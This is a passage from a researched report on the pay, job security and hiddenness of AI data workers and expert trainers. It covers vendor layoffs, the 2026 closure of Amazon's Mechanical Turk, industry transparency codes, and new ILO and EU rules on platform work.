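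GlobalLogic's raters and Google's own engineers do different jobs, so their benefits and standing are easier to compare than their pay. The raters do not get the free lunches and other perks that Google's staff receive. Alphabet, Google's parent company, surveys its full-time employees each year about how to improve its products but leaves out temporary, vendor and contract workers, according to Alphabet Workers Union's *Every Google Worker*. The survey therefore seems to miss useful feedback from raters, who spend their days finding faults in those products.

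The biggest difference between working for a developer and working for its vendor is job security. Both kinds of employee can lose their jobs when the developer no longer needs the work, but a vendor's employees can also lose theirs when the developer moves the work elsewhere. In 2024 Google ended its contract with the vendor Appen and told the Guardian that "new suppliers" would take over. Appen, which had drawn about 30 per cent of its revenue from Google, cut at least 100 of its direct employees. A year earlier, American raters on the contract had won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google gave efficiency as its reason for ending the contract, and the timing alone does not show that the rise played a part, but other raters could reasonably conclude that it did.

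Similar job losses followed decisions by other clients. After its contract with Meta ended in 2025, Telus laid off 2,062 content moderators in Barcelona, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). Economía Digital's *TransPerfect ejecuta un ERE para 266 trabajadores tras perder el contrato* (2026) reported that in October 2026 TransPerfect was cutting 266 of its 1,054 jobs in Spain after losing a contract to train Apple's AI. TransPerfect may not be the firm that employs Luciana.

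These vendors are rather like workers facing a requester with monopsony power. Silva found that one client could provide between 14 and 48 per cent of a vendor's revenue, while each large developer used several vendors. A vendor that refuses a lower price therefore risks losing a large part of its business, while the developer risks some delay. Vendors can respond to lower prices by cutting costs, including wages.

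Evidence comparing the same task in different countries is limited. Fairwork, a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, surveyed crowd workers around the world. According to Silva's summary, workers in poorer countries had substantially worse conditions even when they did the same tasks for the same client equally well or better. An Egyptian focus-group participant told Raymond and colleagues that tasks paying $20 in Egypt paid $450 overseas, but the researchers did not verify these figures.

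### Do the companies' reasons hold up?

Companies attribute these differences to local living costs, the need for security and changing demand. Each factor usually explains only part of the difference.

#### Living costs

The available figures make it possible to compare pay with local standards, although the jobs and yardsticks differ.

| | Pay per hour | Local yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Sama's labellers in Kenya, 2021–22 | $1.32 to $2.00 after tax | $1.52, the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi |
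| Crowd workers in Egypt, 2024 | $1.22 | $1.01, the average hourly rate |
| Data workers in the United States, 2025 | $15 | $7.25, the federal minimum |

The American median was 12 times the Egyptian average, but the Egyptians earned more than was usual where they lived. Irani and Silberman accepted that a low wage in dollars can be a decent local offer. Sama went much further, saying, according to BigDATAwire, that a comparable American wage would be $30 to $45 an hour. But by its own figures, its lowest-paid workers took home $1.46, around the minimum for a receptionist. Sama's range of $1.46 to $3.74 corresponds to roughly $7 to $18 in the United States when measured against the two minimum wages in the table. This comparison is crude, partly because Sama's figures are after tax, but only a very large correction would bring the result to $30.

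Living costs cannot explain pay that varies by language within one country. If Luciana is right, colleagues in Spain who pay the same rents earn different wages because they work on different languages. More than half of the moderators Telus laid off in Barcelona had also begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination by language and origin. Employers may have to pay more for languages that are harder to recruit for in Spain, but those differences would still reflect recruitment rather than living costs.

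#### Security

Some secrecy is justified. People who read private conversations with ChatGPT should not be free to repeat them, and developers have secrets to protect from one another. When Meta agreed to buy 49 per cent of Scale AI in June 2025, Google reportedly cut ties with Scale to keep Meta from learning about Google's strategy and data.

None of this requires workers to conceal their hourly wage, job title or employer's name. A rater's wage reveals nothing about users, and although it might help a rival estimate what Google spends on rating, it would help other raters more. Alphabet had also prevented vendor staff from sharing wage information, according to the Alphabet Workers Union, which was pursuing a federal labour charge over it in 2022.

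Platforms also cite fraud when they refuse to explain why they have suspended someone. In the American survey, 31 per cent of respondents had been suspended, and 88 per cent of those were not paid while suspended. Outlier, a platform for training chatbots, suspended one worker for three months and answered his appeal with what looked like a template. A manager he knew eventually got him reinstated. Platforms could keep their fraud detection methods secret and still have a person review each appeal and compensate honest workers for what they lost.

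#### Changing demand

The amount and kind of rating developers need changes from month to month, and some workers want flexible jobs. About a third of the American respondents had a disability, and several interviewees said they could not manage an ordinary workplace. Scale AI told Silva that people on Remotasks choose when and how much they work, and that safeguards keep their earnings at or above the local minimum wage.

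Variable demand justifies short contracts, but not making workers bear the cost of slack periods. In the American survey, 85 per cent of respondents had to be on call when no tasks were available, and most were not paid for it. If vendors valued that time enough to reserve it, they could have paid for it or offered a higher rate to make up for the uncertainty. GlobalLogic's agency raters had both less security and lower pay than their coworkers.

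Demand was also steadier than the contracts suggest. GlobalLogic classed one rater as temporary for an entire year, and a fifth of the American respondents had worked for the same employer for more than three years. When Google left Appen, it still needed the rating work and moved it to other suppliers, so Appen's raters lost work that continued elsewhere.

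## Highly paid hidden experts and the end of Mechanical Turk (2023 to 2026)

American data workers at vendors such as Telus and GlobalLogic earned a median of $15 an hour in 2025. By October 2026, recruiters were offering lawyers up to $400 an hour for chatbot work that users were just as unlikely to know about. These offers are hard to reconcile with the claim that hiding workers lowers their pay. The closure of Mechanical Turk that autumn is a different test of the claim, because its workers had to find out how much other employers valued years of work done under an ID number.

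### What expert trainers do and earn

As chatbots improved, developers began paying experts for judgements that most people can't make, such as a lawyer's judgement of whether a contract clause would hold up in court. A lawyer might write a question that the chatbot gets wrong, an ideal answer, and a checklist of what any good answer must contain. The developer can then use the checklist to score many of the chatbot's later answers.

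Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI's Outlier are among the main firms that recruit these experts. Mercor started in San Francisco in 2023. By February 2026 it was worth $10 billion and paid around 30,000 people, from doctors to cooks, by the hour, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Most expert trainers are independent contractors who sign confidentiality agreements, and many work on code-named projects without knowing who the client is.

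The rates below come from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) and Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, which both summarise Bloomberg's reporting.

| Expert | Advertised pay per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up chief executives and venture capital partners, at Surge AI | Up to $1,000 | Slashdot |
| Civil rights lawyers | Up to $400 | PYMNTS |
| Condensed matter physicists | $170 | PYMNTS |
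| Software engineers | Up to $120 | PYMNTS |
| Medical secretaries, film directors and private detectives, at Mercor | $20 to $185 | Slashdot |

These are advertised rates, and several are maximums. Slashdot reports that Mercor pays its trainers a total of over $1.5 million a day. Divided among 30,000 people, that is about $50 a day or $350 a week each. A lawyer on $400 an hour would earn the weekly amount in 53 minutes. The payment total and the number of trainers come from different months, so the estimate is rough, but most of Mercor's trainers must either work very few hours or earn much less than the advertised rates.

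Pay also varies greatly between firms. *The AI Training Rate Card*, published by the commercial job board AITraining.jobs, compared rates for roles open to US residents on 4 December 2026. Within a typical kind of work, the best-paying platform advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying. The widest gap was in law, medicine and finance, where Surge AI advertised $300 an hour and Volga Partners $24. That category could include both surgeons and bookkeepers, so some of the gap probably reflects different jobs.

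Almost 4,000 open roles on the site stated an hourly rate, whereas Mechanical Turk workers saw only a price per task. Expert trainers can therefore compare offers more easily than crowd workers could.

Few data workers get such offers. ADM+S, an Australian research centre that studies automated decision-making, published an account by a researcher who had interviewed data workers. Specialists with PhD-level qualifications in richer countries typically earned A$400 to A$800 an hour, but such tasks were rare. Most interviewees did general work, such as drawing boxes on images for self-driving cars, and normally received as little as A$6 a day or even less.

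### Pay cuts and unpaid preparation

In November 2025, Mercor ended a large project for Meta, code-named Musen, and told thousands of contractors that the reason was "project scope changes". It soon offered them similar work on a project called Nova at $16 an hour, $5 less than before, as Business Insider reported. Ngo (2025), in *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, dates the announcement to 11 November. A contractor working 30 hours a week would have lost $150, or 24 per cent of their weekly pay. The new rate was below California's minimum wage of $16.50. That minimum does not cover independent contractors, but some trainers have sued to be recognised as employees.

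The company, the workers and apparently the work were much the same before and after the cut. The workers were just as hidden from users, so a change in their visibility cannot explain why their pay fell. More likely, Mercor expected enough of them to accept $16 because thousands had just lost the same project at once. Confidentiality may have weakened their position, since people who cannot describe their work to another employer have less bargaining power. But Mercor could probably have cut the rate even if every contractor had been free to talk about the job.

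Other trainers describe slower cuts. One wrote in The Spinoff, a New Zealand news site, that their pay fell in steps of $5 to $25 an hour for a set number of minutes, with about $14 an hour after that. They also had to do unpaid training, sometimes for hours. If the higher rate covered the first half of a one-hour task, the task would pay $19.50. Fifteen minutes of unpaid preparation would lower the effective rate to $15.60 an hour, close to the median in the American survey of data workers.

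A trainer quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* spent two hours preparing for a project that never started. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, reports that many remote trainers in Europe and the United States get no pay for training, meetings or discussions with managers.

The newsletter Breaking Even This Week gives more dramatic figures for Outlier, reporting that effective pay fell from about $50 to $20 an hour and that workers described 40 hours of unpaid onboarding. These figures are weaker evidence than the email Business Insider saw, because the newsletter was summarising another outlet's investigation. A trainer who did 40 unpaid hours and then worked 40 hours at $50 before the project closed would have earned an average of $25 an hour.

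Many of these experts also needed the money. *I Work in Hollywood*, a first-person essay, recounts learning about Mercor in an unofficial Facebook group for members of the Writers Guild of America. Some members were asking where to find food banks, and one woman wrote that Mercor was paying writers $150 an hour. Writers who were short of work could still get a high rate, presumably because the client wanted professionals. But people who need the next payment for rent can't easily refuse a lower rate. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes even the most elite trainers as expendable.

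### Hidden and visible work, low and high pay

Some hidden workers earn a lot and some earn little, and the same is true of visible workers, so the claim about pay is false if it is meant to apply to every worker.

Ride-hailing and delivery drivers are visible to their customers. Krista Pawloski, the Turkopticon organiser, compared Mechanical Turk's income and flexible hours with those of ride-hailing and Amazon's own delivery work, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). This is a worker's comparison, not a measurement of drivers' pay, so a firmer example of visible, low-paid work is the job in a Bangladeshi clothing shop where Abdullah, from Rahman and Sultana's study, earned about $100 a month. Lawyers with their own clients do work that is visible and well paid. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put American lawyers' median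 pay at about $151,000 a year in May 2024, or roughly $73 an hour for full-time work.

| | Low pay | High pay |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden from the product's users | General data labellers: as little as A$6 a day (ADM+S) | Lawyers who train AI: up to $400 an hour (PYMNTS) |
| Visible to customers | Ride-hailing and delivery drivers, whose work Pawloski compared with Mechanical Turk (The Next Web) | Lawyers in ordinary practice: a median of about $73 an hour (Bureau of Labor Statistics) |

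Hiding workers is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for low pay, since visible workers can earn little and some hidden workers earn a great deal. But hiding could still lower pay. If it cut everyone's pay by a fifth, a lawyer who would have earned $500 an hour would get $400 and a labeller who would have earned $2.50 would get $2, yet every box in the table would still have an example in it. The table shows that scarce skills can outweigh any effect of hiding, but not how large that effect is.

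Expert trainers are also hidden in fewer ways than Mechanical Turk workers were. Recruiters check their qualifications and use them to sell the service, while a requester on Mechanical Turk saw little more than a worker's ID and approval rating. A lawyer can prove their ability with a degree and a licence, and doesn't need to mention the AI work on a CV. Someone who has labelled photographs for five years may have no other evidence of their skill, so a confidentiality agreement, or a platform that doesn't share their work record, harms them more.

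Lawyers' pay also depends on their other options. Most lawyers would turn down a recruiter who offered $20 an hour and work for their ordinary clients instead, whether or not anyone knew who trained the chatbot. A labeller with no comparable job to return to has to rely more on finding a better requester, proving their skill or joining with other workers, and keeping workers hidden can interfere with all of these. Hiding workers therefore plausibly lowers pay mainly for those who are easy to replace. The lawyers' high rates are consistent with that but do not prove it.

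### Amazon closes Mechanical Turk

In July 2026, Amazon announced that Mechanical Turk would take no new customers from 30 July. *Amazon's Mechanical Turk service now on life support* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that existing users would "not be impacted by this change". On 25 August, news broke that the platform would close on 30 September.

Amazon said only that it had made the decision "following an assessment", and The Next Web found no statement beyond the banner on the website. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* (2026) reported that two related labelling services, SageMaker Ground Truth and Amazon Augmented AI, had also closed to new customers on 30 July. This suggests that Amazon was losing interest in selling human labelling more generally.

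Pawloski thought the platform had been declining for years because Amazon put fewer resources into it and workers moved to rivals such as Prolific. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) points out that AI systems were taking over some of the simple tasks. Both explanations are plausible and compatible, but Amazon has not confirmed either.

Kauffman writes that only a fraction of workers and requesters saw the banner, and that most of the workers she encountered learned of the closure from one another. Amazon's email arrived two days later. As an organiser, she probably met more forum users than a random sample would include, and workers without such contacts may have found out even later. *‘Losing a piece of my life’* (Schlosser, 2026) describes both nostalgia and anxiety on the forums.

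Pawloski had tagged photographs on Mechanical Turk during maternity leave in 2008. She turned to it full-time in 2012, after losing her job, so that she could care for her son, who has special needs. In her In These Times essay on the closure, *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*, she claims that Amazon kept workers anonymous to keep their labour "cheap and unorganized". In her experience, workers had to find one another on outside sites, which supports the claim that anonymity hindered organising. But she offers no evidence of Amazon's motive, and Sharon Chiarella, who once ran the platform, had given efficiency and protection from discrimination as the reasons for anonymity.

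### Workers who used language models

By the time Mechanical Turk closed, some of its workers had been automating their own tasks for at least three years. In 2023, researchers in Switzerland estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of workers on a text-summarising task had used a language model. The Next Web reported the upper figure as if it applied to the platform's workers in general, but the study covered only that task. Summarising text takes a person some time, and language models do it well. Workers would have had less reason to use one for a quick task, such as saying whether a photograph contained a dog.

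A worker paid by the task has an incentive to use a language model. Suppose a summary pays $1 and takes ten minutes to write, which works out to $6 an hour. If a language model cuts that to three minutes, including time to check the result, the worker earns $20 an hour. The requester can't see how the worker produced the summary, so in this case hiding the work raises the worker's effective hourly pay.

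The gain may not last. Requesters who only want a decent summary can use the language model directly and pay nobody, while those who want human writing, perhaps to study how people summarise or to train a new model, do not get what they paid for. If many workers submit machine-written text, these requesters may stop trusting the platform, and careful workers who write everything themselves will lose work too. Approval ratings may not help requesters find the careful workers, because a requester might well approve a fluent summary by a machine.

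Vendors of expert judgement have the same problem, with more money at stake. They generally forbid trainers to use AI, and some install software that monitors trainers' computers. This lets the vendor see more of what trainers do, though the trainers remain hidden from users. Monitoring can protect honest trainers from suspicion, but a vendor can also use it to deduct pay for time that looks unproductive, such as time spent thinking.

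### What workers could take with them

Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026) said that workers would still be paid for approved tasks after 30 September. Requesters had until 30 October to approve or reject pending work, after which Amazon would approve it automatically. Workers originally had until the same date to check their payment details, which Amazon later extended by a month. They can look up their transaction history until 28 January 2027.

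The 30 days for approvals followed Amazon's usual policy, but the closure removed one reason for requesters to be honest. A requester who rejected good work in July risked losing future workers on the platform, but in October that risk was gone. Under the formula in Benson and colleagues' research on reputation, a requester who expects no further profits gains nothing by paying workers, however many of them know its record. Universities and companies that hire elsewhere still had reasons to behave well, and automatic approval protected workers whose requesters did nothing. How many requesters used the final month to reject good work is unknown.

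The FAQs mention no severance pay and no way to transfer an approval rating. A worker with 50,000 approved tasks and a 99 per cent rating would therefore start on another platform much like a newcomer. A list of payments might help with a tax return, but it is little evidence of how accurate the work was. Amazon held each worker's rating and could have issued a certificate that other platforms could verify. Pallais's experiment on oDesk suggests that such a record might have been valuable.

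Workers also had trouble identifying the companies they worked for. Pawloski once spent a day saying "Hey Google" into a microphone 72 times, but is only "pretty sure" who the client was. Turkopticon had collected more than half a million reviews of requesters by the end, but if a requester used an invented name, its reviews won't help workers recognise the company on another platform.

The workers' invisibility explains only part of this, since requesters, who were Amazon's paying customers, got the same five weeks' notice. Pawloski told CNBC that some insurance and travel companies were scrambling for alternatives. Requesters got their unused deposits back, but that money was already theirs, just as workers' earnings belonged to the workers. The lack of compensation has more to do with the workers' legal status. In the United States, large employers must usually give 60 days' notice of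 a mass layoff, but that rule protects employees, not independent contractors, and federal law does not require severance pay even for employees.

Because Mechanical Turk's workers were hidden, their losses are harder to count. Amazon's documentation gives a figure of more than 500,000 workers, but the company has not said how many were still active. Newspapers could report exactly how many moderators Telus laid off in Barcelona, but nobody outside Amazon can give a comparable number for Mechanical Turk or say how many of its workers depended on the income. That makes it harder for a government or a charity to know how much help these workers need.

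### Replacement by AI and the demand for simple labelling

The market for training data has grown as Mechanical Turk has declined, but more of the growth seems to be in skilled work. Experts now make up 30 per cent of participants on Prolific, according to PYMNTS. Scale AI reportedly closed a team of generalist contractors in Dallas in October 2025 to focus on expert work, though the source is again Breaking Even This Week.

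Simple labelling has not disappeared. Seventy per cent of Prolific's participants are not experts, and most of the people interviewed for the ADM+S article still did general tasks. Data annotator is fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing American jobs, but the title could cover both a physicist and someone drawing boxes around objects in images. None of these figures shows how many simple tasks remain or how their price has changed.

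If a language model can label a product review as accurately as a person for a tenth of a cent, requesters have little reason to pay a worker five cents, and telling shoppers about the workers who used to label the reviews would not change that. If the model can handle only 95 per cent of the reviews, workers are left with the hardest 5 per cent. Pay per review might rise because the remaining work needs more judgement, or fall because everyone who labelled the easier reviews now competes for it.

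When AI replaces workers, more people compete for the work it cannot yet do, which can also lower pay for that work. The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026) describes tens of thousands of tech workers who had lost jobs or could not find new ones and were now training AI. In the American survey of data workers, 36 per cent believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs, and 52 per cent believed they were training it to replace other people's, according to CWA, the parent union of the Alphabet Workers Union.

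The timing helps to distinguish the effect on pay of replacing workers with language models from the effect of hiding them. The typical Mechanical Turk worker already earned only $2 to $3 an hour in the mid-2010s, when language models could not yet do most of the work, so replacement cannot explain the low pay then. Rates for some AI trainers fell in 2025, but there is little sign that the trainers were more hidden than in 2024. Competition from other workers, and in some tasks from AI, better explains those cuts.

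## Attempts to make the workers visible (2018 to 2026)

Since 2018, researchers, AI companies, governments and workers have tried to make different parts of data work visible. Some told buyers how long workers spent on their tasks, others told the public how platforms behaved, and new laws would let workers know how software evaluates them. Pay rose in a few cases, mostly where a buyer had already decided to pay more or where workers had organised.

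### Tools and codes for buyers

A requester who wants to pay the minimum wage has to know how long a task takes, and many guess badly. In 2019 Mark Whiting, Grant Hugh and Michael Bernstein released Fair Work, a script that requesters could add to a Mechanical Turk task with one line of code. Workers reported how long the task had taken, and the script combined their answers and automatically paid them a bonus if the pay fell short of a minimum wage. If a requester offered 50 cents for a task that typically took ten minutes, each worker would get a bonus of 71 cents, bringing the total to $1.21, or about $7.25 an hour.

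The script estimated fair prices more accurately than requesters did, and the times workers reported were close to those the researchers observed. It raised pay wherever the original price was too low, but only if the requester chose to install it. It also paid workers only for time spent on the task, not for searching and waiting.

In *Design Activism for Minimum Wage Crowd Work*, Mankar, Shah and Lease (2017) asked requesters and workers whether tasks should have to pay at least the minimum wage. Most requesters supported the idea, but only 20 per cent would enforce it. The researchers also posted a dummy task that told workers they could not do it because it paid less than their local minimum wage. Among those who gave an opinion, two-thirds of Indians favoured such a rule and two-thirds of Americans opposed it.

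The split makes sense if workers were thinking about who would lose tasks. Under a rule based on local minimum wages, a task paying $3 an hour could stay open to many workers in India but would close to every worker in the United States. The requester could then raise the pay or do without the American workers.

Other tools instead gave workers information about pay. Saito and colleagues describe CrowdWorkers, a browser extension that collected records of completed tasks and showed the average hourly wage for each available task. This could help workers avoid poorly paid tasks, but it did not require anyone to offer better pay.

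The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies and researchers, wrote rules for larger buyers. Its *Data Enrichment Sourcing Guidelines* (2022) tell AI developers to pay data workers at least their local living wage, and to allow for the task's difficulty and the time spent on related activities. If the local living wage is $3 an hour, a four-minute task should pay at least 20 cents, or 25 cents if the worker also needs a minute to read the instructions.

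The organisation later turned these rules into questions. Its *Transparency Template* (2024) asks development teams whether they pay workers in cash, whether they pay for all completed work, and whether the rate covers time spent on training and finding tasks. Its *Data Enrichment Vendor Engagement Guidance* (2024) suggests asking vendors how they set their rates and whether they check those rates, for example with a timed run-through.

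These questions make it harder for a developer to claim it didn't know about working conditions, as OpenAI did about those at Sama. But the answers go to the buyer, so they help workers bargain only if the buyer passes them on.

The Partnership on AI reports that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, helped develop the guidelines and adopted them throughout its organisation. This suggests that a large buyer can use them, but it isn't evidence that anyone's pay rose, since DeepMind may already have been paying a living wage on many projects.

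### Public scores

The Fairwork research project, which is unrelated to the script of almost the same name, scores platforms out of ten on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. It published its first ratings of online work platforms in 2021. An online platform earns one point for pay if workers are paid on time and for all completed work, and a second if they earn at least the local minimum wage.

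Workers, clients and governments can use the scores to see which platforms can show that they meet these standards. A platform has a reason to improve if clients care about its score or workers can go elsewhere. Neither is certain, particularly in countries where people have few other ways to earn money. A platform can gain points by improving its contracts or appeals process, so a higher score does not necessarily mean higher pay.

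*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scored ten AI developers on how much they disclosed, using 100 yes-or-no indicators. Seven of these concerned data labour, including whether the developer disclosed where its data workers lived, what they earned and which outside firms it used. Hugging Face scored six of the seven points for BLOOMZ, an openly developed model. The other nine developers scored six points in total, and five of them scored none.

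The index measures what the public can find out, so a developer can earn the point for wages by disclosing that it pays $1.50 an hour. Higher scores would raise pay only if customers, journalists or workers used the information, and most developers disclosed almost no labour information for them to use.

Fourteen companies submitted reports on their own practices for the 2024 edition, which kept data labour as a category. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that six companies' total scores then fell, including drops of 37 points at Mistral, 29 at Meta and 14 at OpenAI. These totals cover everything from computing power to usage policies, so they do not show whether disclosure about workers also fell. But Silva found that Amazon, Google and Meta were still refusing to name their annotation suppliers in 2025.

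### Two new laws on platform work

Buyers can ignore codes and scores, but two recent legal instruments would create binding duties. The first is the International Labour Organization's Convention 193, which the organisation's annual conference adopted on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Delegates vote individually, and each country sends four: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) lists the United States and New Zealand among the opponents, and Bangladesh and the United Kingdom among those abstaining.

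The second is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The table compares its main rules with those of the convention, which De Stefano (2026) quotes at length in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*.

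| | Convention 193 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Employment status | Governments must ensure correct classification, based mainly on how people work and get paid | Courts presume employment if facts indicate direction and control; the platform must prove otherwise |
| Pay | Platforms must pay what is due, on time and in full; only employees must get the minimum wage | Sets no rate; people found to be employees gain national protections |
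| Information | Pay, deductions, and how automated systems affect the work | How automated systems work, including grounds for refusing payment or closing an account |
| Automated decisions | Written explanations on request, and review of non-payment or suspension, with "appropriate human involvement" | A person must decide to suspend or close an account; written reasons for refusing payment |
| Intermediaries | Governments must divide duties between platforms and intermediaries | Equal protection for people hired through intermediaries, with shared liability where appropriate |

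#### Pay and rejected work

Neither instrument guarantees a minimum wage to a self-employed crowd worker. Under Article 10 of the convention, governments must "give consideration" to whether people outside an employment relationship should have a minimum wage, so a government could decide against it. The convention limits the minimum wage to employees, although *ILO Adopts a Convention Governing Platform Workers* (MacDonald, Wijekoon and Congiu, 2026), a summary by lawyers for employers, is written as if all platform workers were covered.

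The duty to pay in full is also limited, because it covers only what is "due" under the law or the contract. Mechanical Turk's contract let requesters refuse to pay for work, so nothing was due after a rejection. A worker could ask for a review if software had made the decision, but a platform of that kind could argue, under either instrument, that the requester had rejected the work and the platform had only passed on the result. Courts would have to decide whether to accept that argument.

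Workers would learn more than Amazon used to tell them, but neither instrument requires a platform to tell them how much a task is likely to pay per hour or how much the client is paying for it, which may be what they most want to know. The convention also requires governments to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information. De Stefano, who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, argues that platforms cannot use this clause to withhold information that workers need to understand their pay. A vendor that wants to keep its client's price secret will probably interpret it differently.

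#### Ratings that workers can keep

Article 9 of the directive addresses one loss that workers suffered when Mechanical Turk closed. It lets people take the data from their work with them, including ratings and reviews, and have the platform send it straight to another company. The right came too late for Mechanical Turk's European workers, because Amazon closed the platform nine weeks before the deadline. The article also does not require the new platform to recognise a worker's old rating.

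The convention has no equivalent. It gives workers the right to see, correct and erase their personal data, which would help someone with a false rejection on their record but would not require a platform to transfer a good rating.

#### Whether a crowd worker is an employee

Both instruments require courts to look past the contract, much as the American judges did in the DialAmerica case. The directive goes further by shifting the burden of proof to the platform once a worker shows facts that indicate direction and control. The platform must then prove that the worker was not an employee. This helps people who cannot see how the platform's software works, since the platform has the records.

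A crowd worker who does four-minute tasks for hundreds of requesters could still have trouble with the first step. There is an encouraging precedent from December 2020, when Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled in favour of a man who had used an app to find small jobs, such as photographing product displays in shops and petrol stations. He had done almost 3,000 jobs in 11 months. He was free to refuse any of them, but the court found that he was an employee because the app's system of levels gave better access to jobs to those who kept accepting them. An approval rating that unlocks better tasks could have a similar effect.

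#### Progress towards enforcement

No country appears to have ratified the convention by early December 2026. In September, trade unions in Mauritius were still pressing their labour minister to ratify it, according to *Mauritius*, a report by BWI, an international federation of building workers' unions. The convention enters into force 12 months after two countries have registered their ratifications, according to the law firm Garrigues, so it cannot take effect before December 2027 unless two countries have already registered theirs. It would bind only the countries that ratified it. MacDonald and colleagues think the United States, home to many of the largest buyers, is unlikely to ratify it.

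The ILO cannot enforce its treaties itself. Its members can file complaints that lead to investigations, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters, and workers may be able to sue a platform once their country has put the convention into law. Delegates also ran out of time to finish a companion document with more detailed guidance for governments.

The directive is further along, but most governments missed its deadline. The day before it, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted three countries that had adopted the necessary laws and eight, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. Lithuania was the fourth to adopt them, joining Estonia, Italy and Slovakia, according to Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Malta and Cyprus already had laws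 that gave platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive.

The delay matters because a worker generally cannot sue a private company under a directive that their country has not put into law. Governments that miss the deadline risk fines. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for being late with a directive to protect whistle-blowers. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that unions also warn that some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws when they implement the directive.

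### When the platform or the client is abroad

The directive applies to work done inside the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters. It therefore covers an American platform's workers in the EU but not a European platform's workers in Kenya. Platforms will also have to declare work in the country where it takes place, even when they are based elsewhere, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

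| Worker | Platform | EU directive | Convention 193, once in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| In Estonia | In the United States | Covered | Covered if Estonia ratifies |
| In Kenya | In Estonia | Not covered | Probably covered if Kenya ratifies |
| In Kenya | In Kenya, with an American client | Not covered | Covered if Kenya ratifies |

The convention could therefore help many more of the lowest-paid workers, but only if their own governments ratify and can enforce it. It applies to platforms operating in a country and people working there. A platform with no office or bank account in Kenya might dispute that it operates there, and a Kenyan labour inspector would have little to seize. Article 19 provides only that the law of the country where the work takes place should "preferably" govern the contract, so Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No 193* (2026) goes too far in stating that platforms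 cannot avoid the convention by operating across borders. De Stefano argues that another article, on access to remedies, should stop platforms from forcing workers to sue in a distant country, where suing would cost more than their claim is worth.

Both instruments place duties on platforms and on any intermediaries that supply the workers, but not on an AI developer that buys labels from a platform and only receives the finished work. They may not cover vendors with salaried staff either. Both definitions of a platform depend on automated systems, so a firm like Sama, which has managers and shifts, could argue that it is an ordinary outsourcing company. Its workers would then have to rely on general employment law.

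### Associations, dismissals and lawsuits

Kenyan data workers launched the Data Labelers Association in Nairobi in early 2025, without waiting for the convention, and 339 people joined in its first week. The association makes workers visible to one another as well as to the public, which few of the other measures do. But its members work for many platforms and vendors, so no single employer has to negotiate with it. Koebler still found Kenyan workers underpaid in March 2026.

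Kenya's courts have allowed workers to sue a foreign client of their employer. More than 180 people who had moderated Facebook posts at Sama's office in Nairobi sued Sama and Facebook's parent company, Meta, in 2023. Meta objected that it was a foreign company and not their employer. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that the case against Meta could go ahead in Kenya. The ruling meant that a long chain of contractors was not enough to keep the client out of court, but it did not establish that Meta owed the moderators anything.

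American raters on Google's contract with Appen got the clearest pay rise. They had organised with the Alphabet Workers Union before Google ended the contract. In August 2025, more than 200 people working on Google's AI products through another contractor, GlobalLogic, lost their jobs in at least two rounds of cuts, according to Wired. Some had been comparing their pay and organising with the same union. Two workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the right to organise in the United States, that GlobalLogic had dismissed them unfairly. One said the dismissal was for raising pay transparency.

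Automation may have been another reason for the cuts. Internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic was using raters' work to train an AI system to do the rating. Google said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were responsible for the raters' working conditions, much as OpenAI had said about Sama. Google could still make this argument because of the contracts, even though newspapers had been writing about its raters for years.

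In California, trainers have gone to court over their employment status. A worker sued Scale AI in December 2024, alleging that it had underpaid him by wrongly classifying him as an independent contractor. Another brought a similar case against Surge AI in May 2025 and also complained of unpaid training. Californian law is favourable to such claims, because it treats workers as employees unless the company can prove three things:

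- the worker is free from its control
- the work falls outside its usual business
- the worker has an independent business doing that kind of work

The second is difficult for a company whose business is supplying training data. A worker who wins would be entitled to at least the state minimum wage, including for compulsory training. These cases could therefore raise pay far more directly than a transparency score. The minimum wage would make no difference to a lawyer earning $400 an hour, but payment for training might. The US Department of Labor also investigated whether Scale complied with federal wage law, but dropped the case in May 2025.

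### Visibility without bargaining power

Food couriers meet their customers in person, but this visibility has not guaranteed them decent pay. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a survey of about 1,000 couriers in Paris and Bordeaux, who earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, about a third of the French minimum wage. More than half had gone a whole day without a proper meal in the previous year because they could not afford one. Most delivery platforms in France treat couriers as self-employed, so the minimum wage does not protect them.

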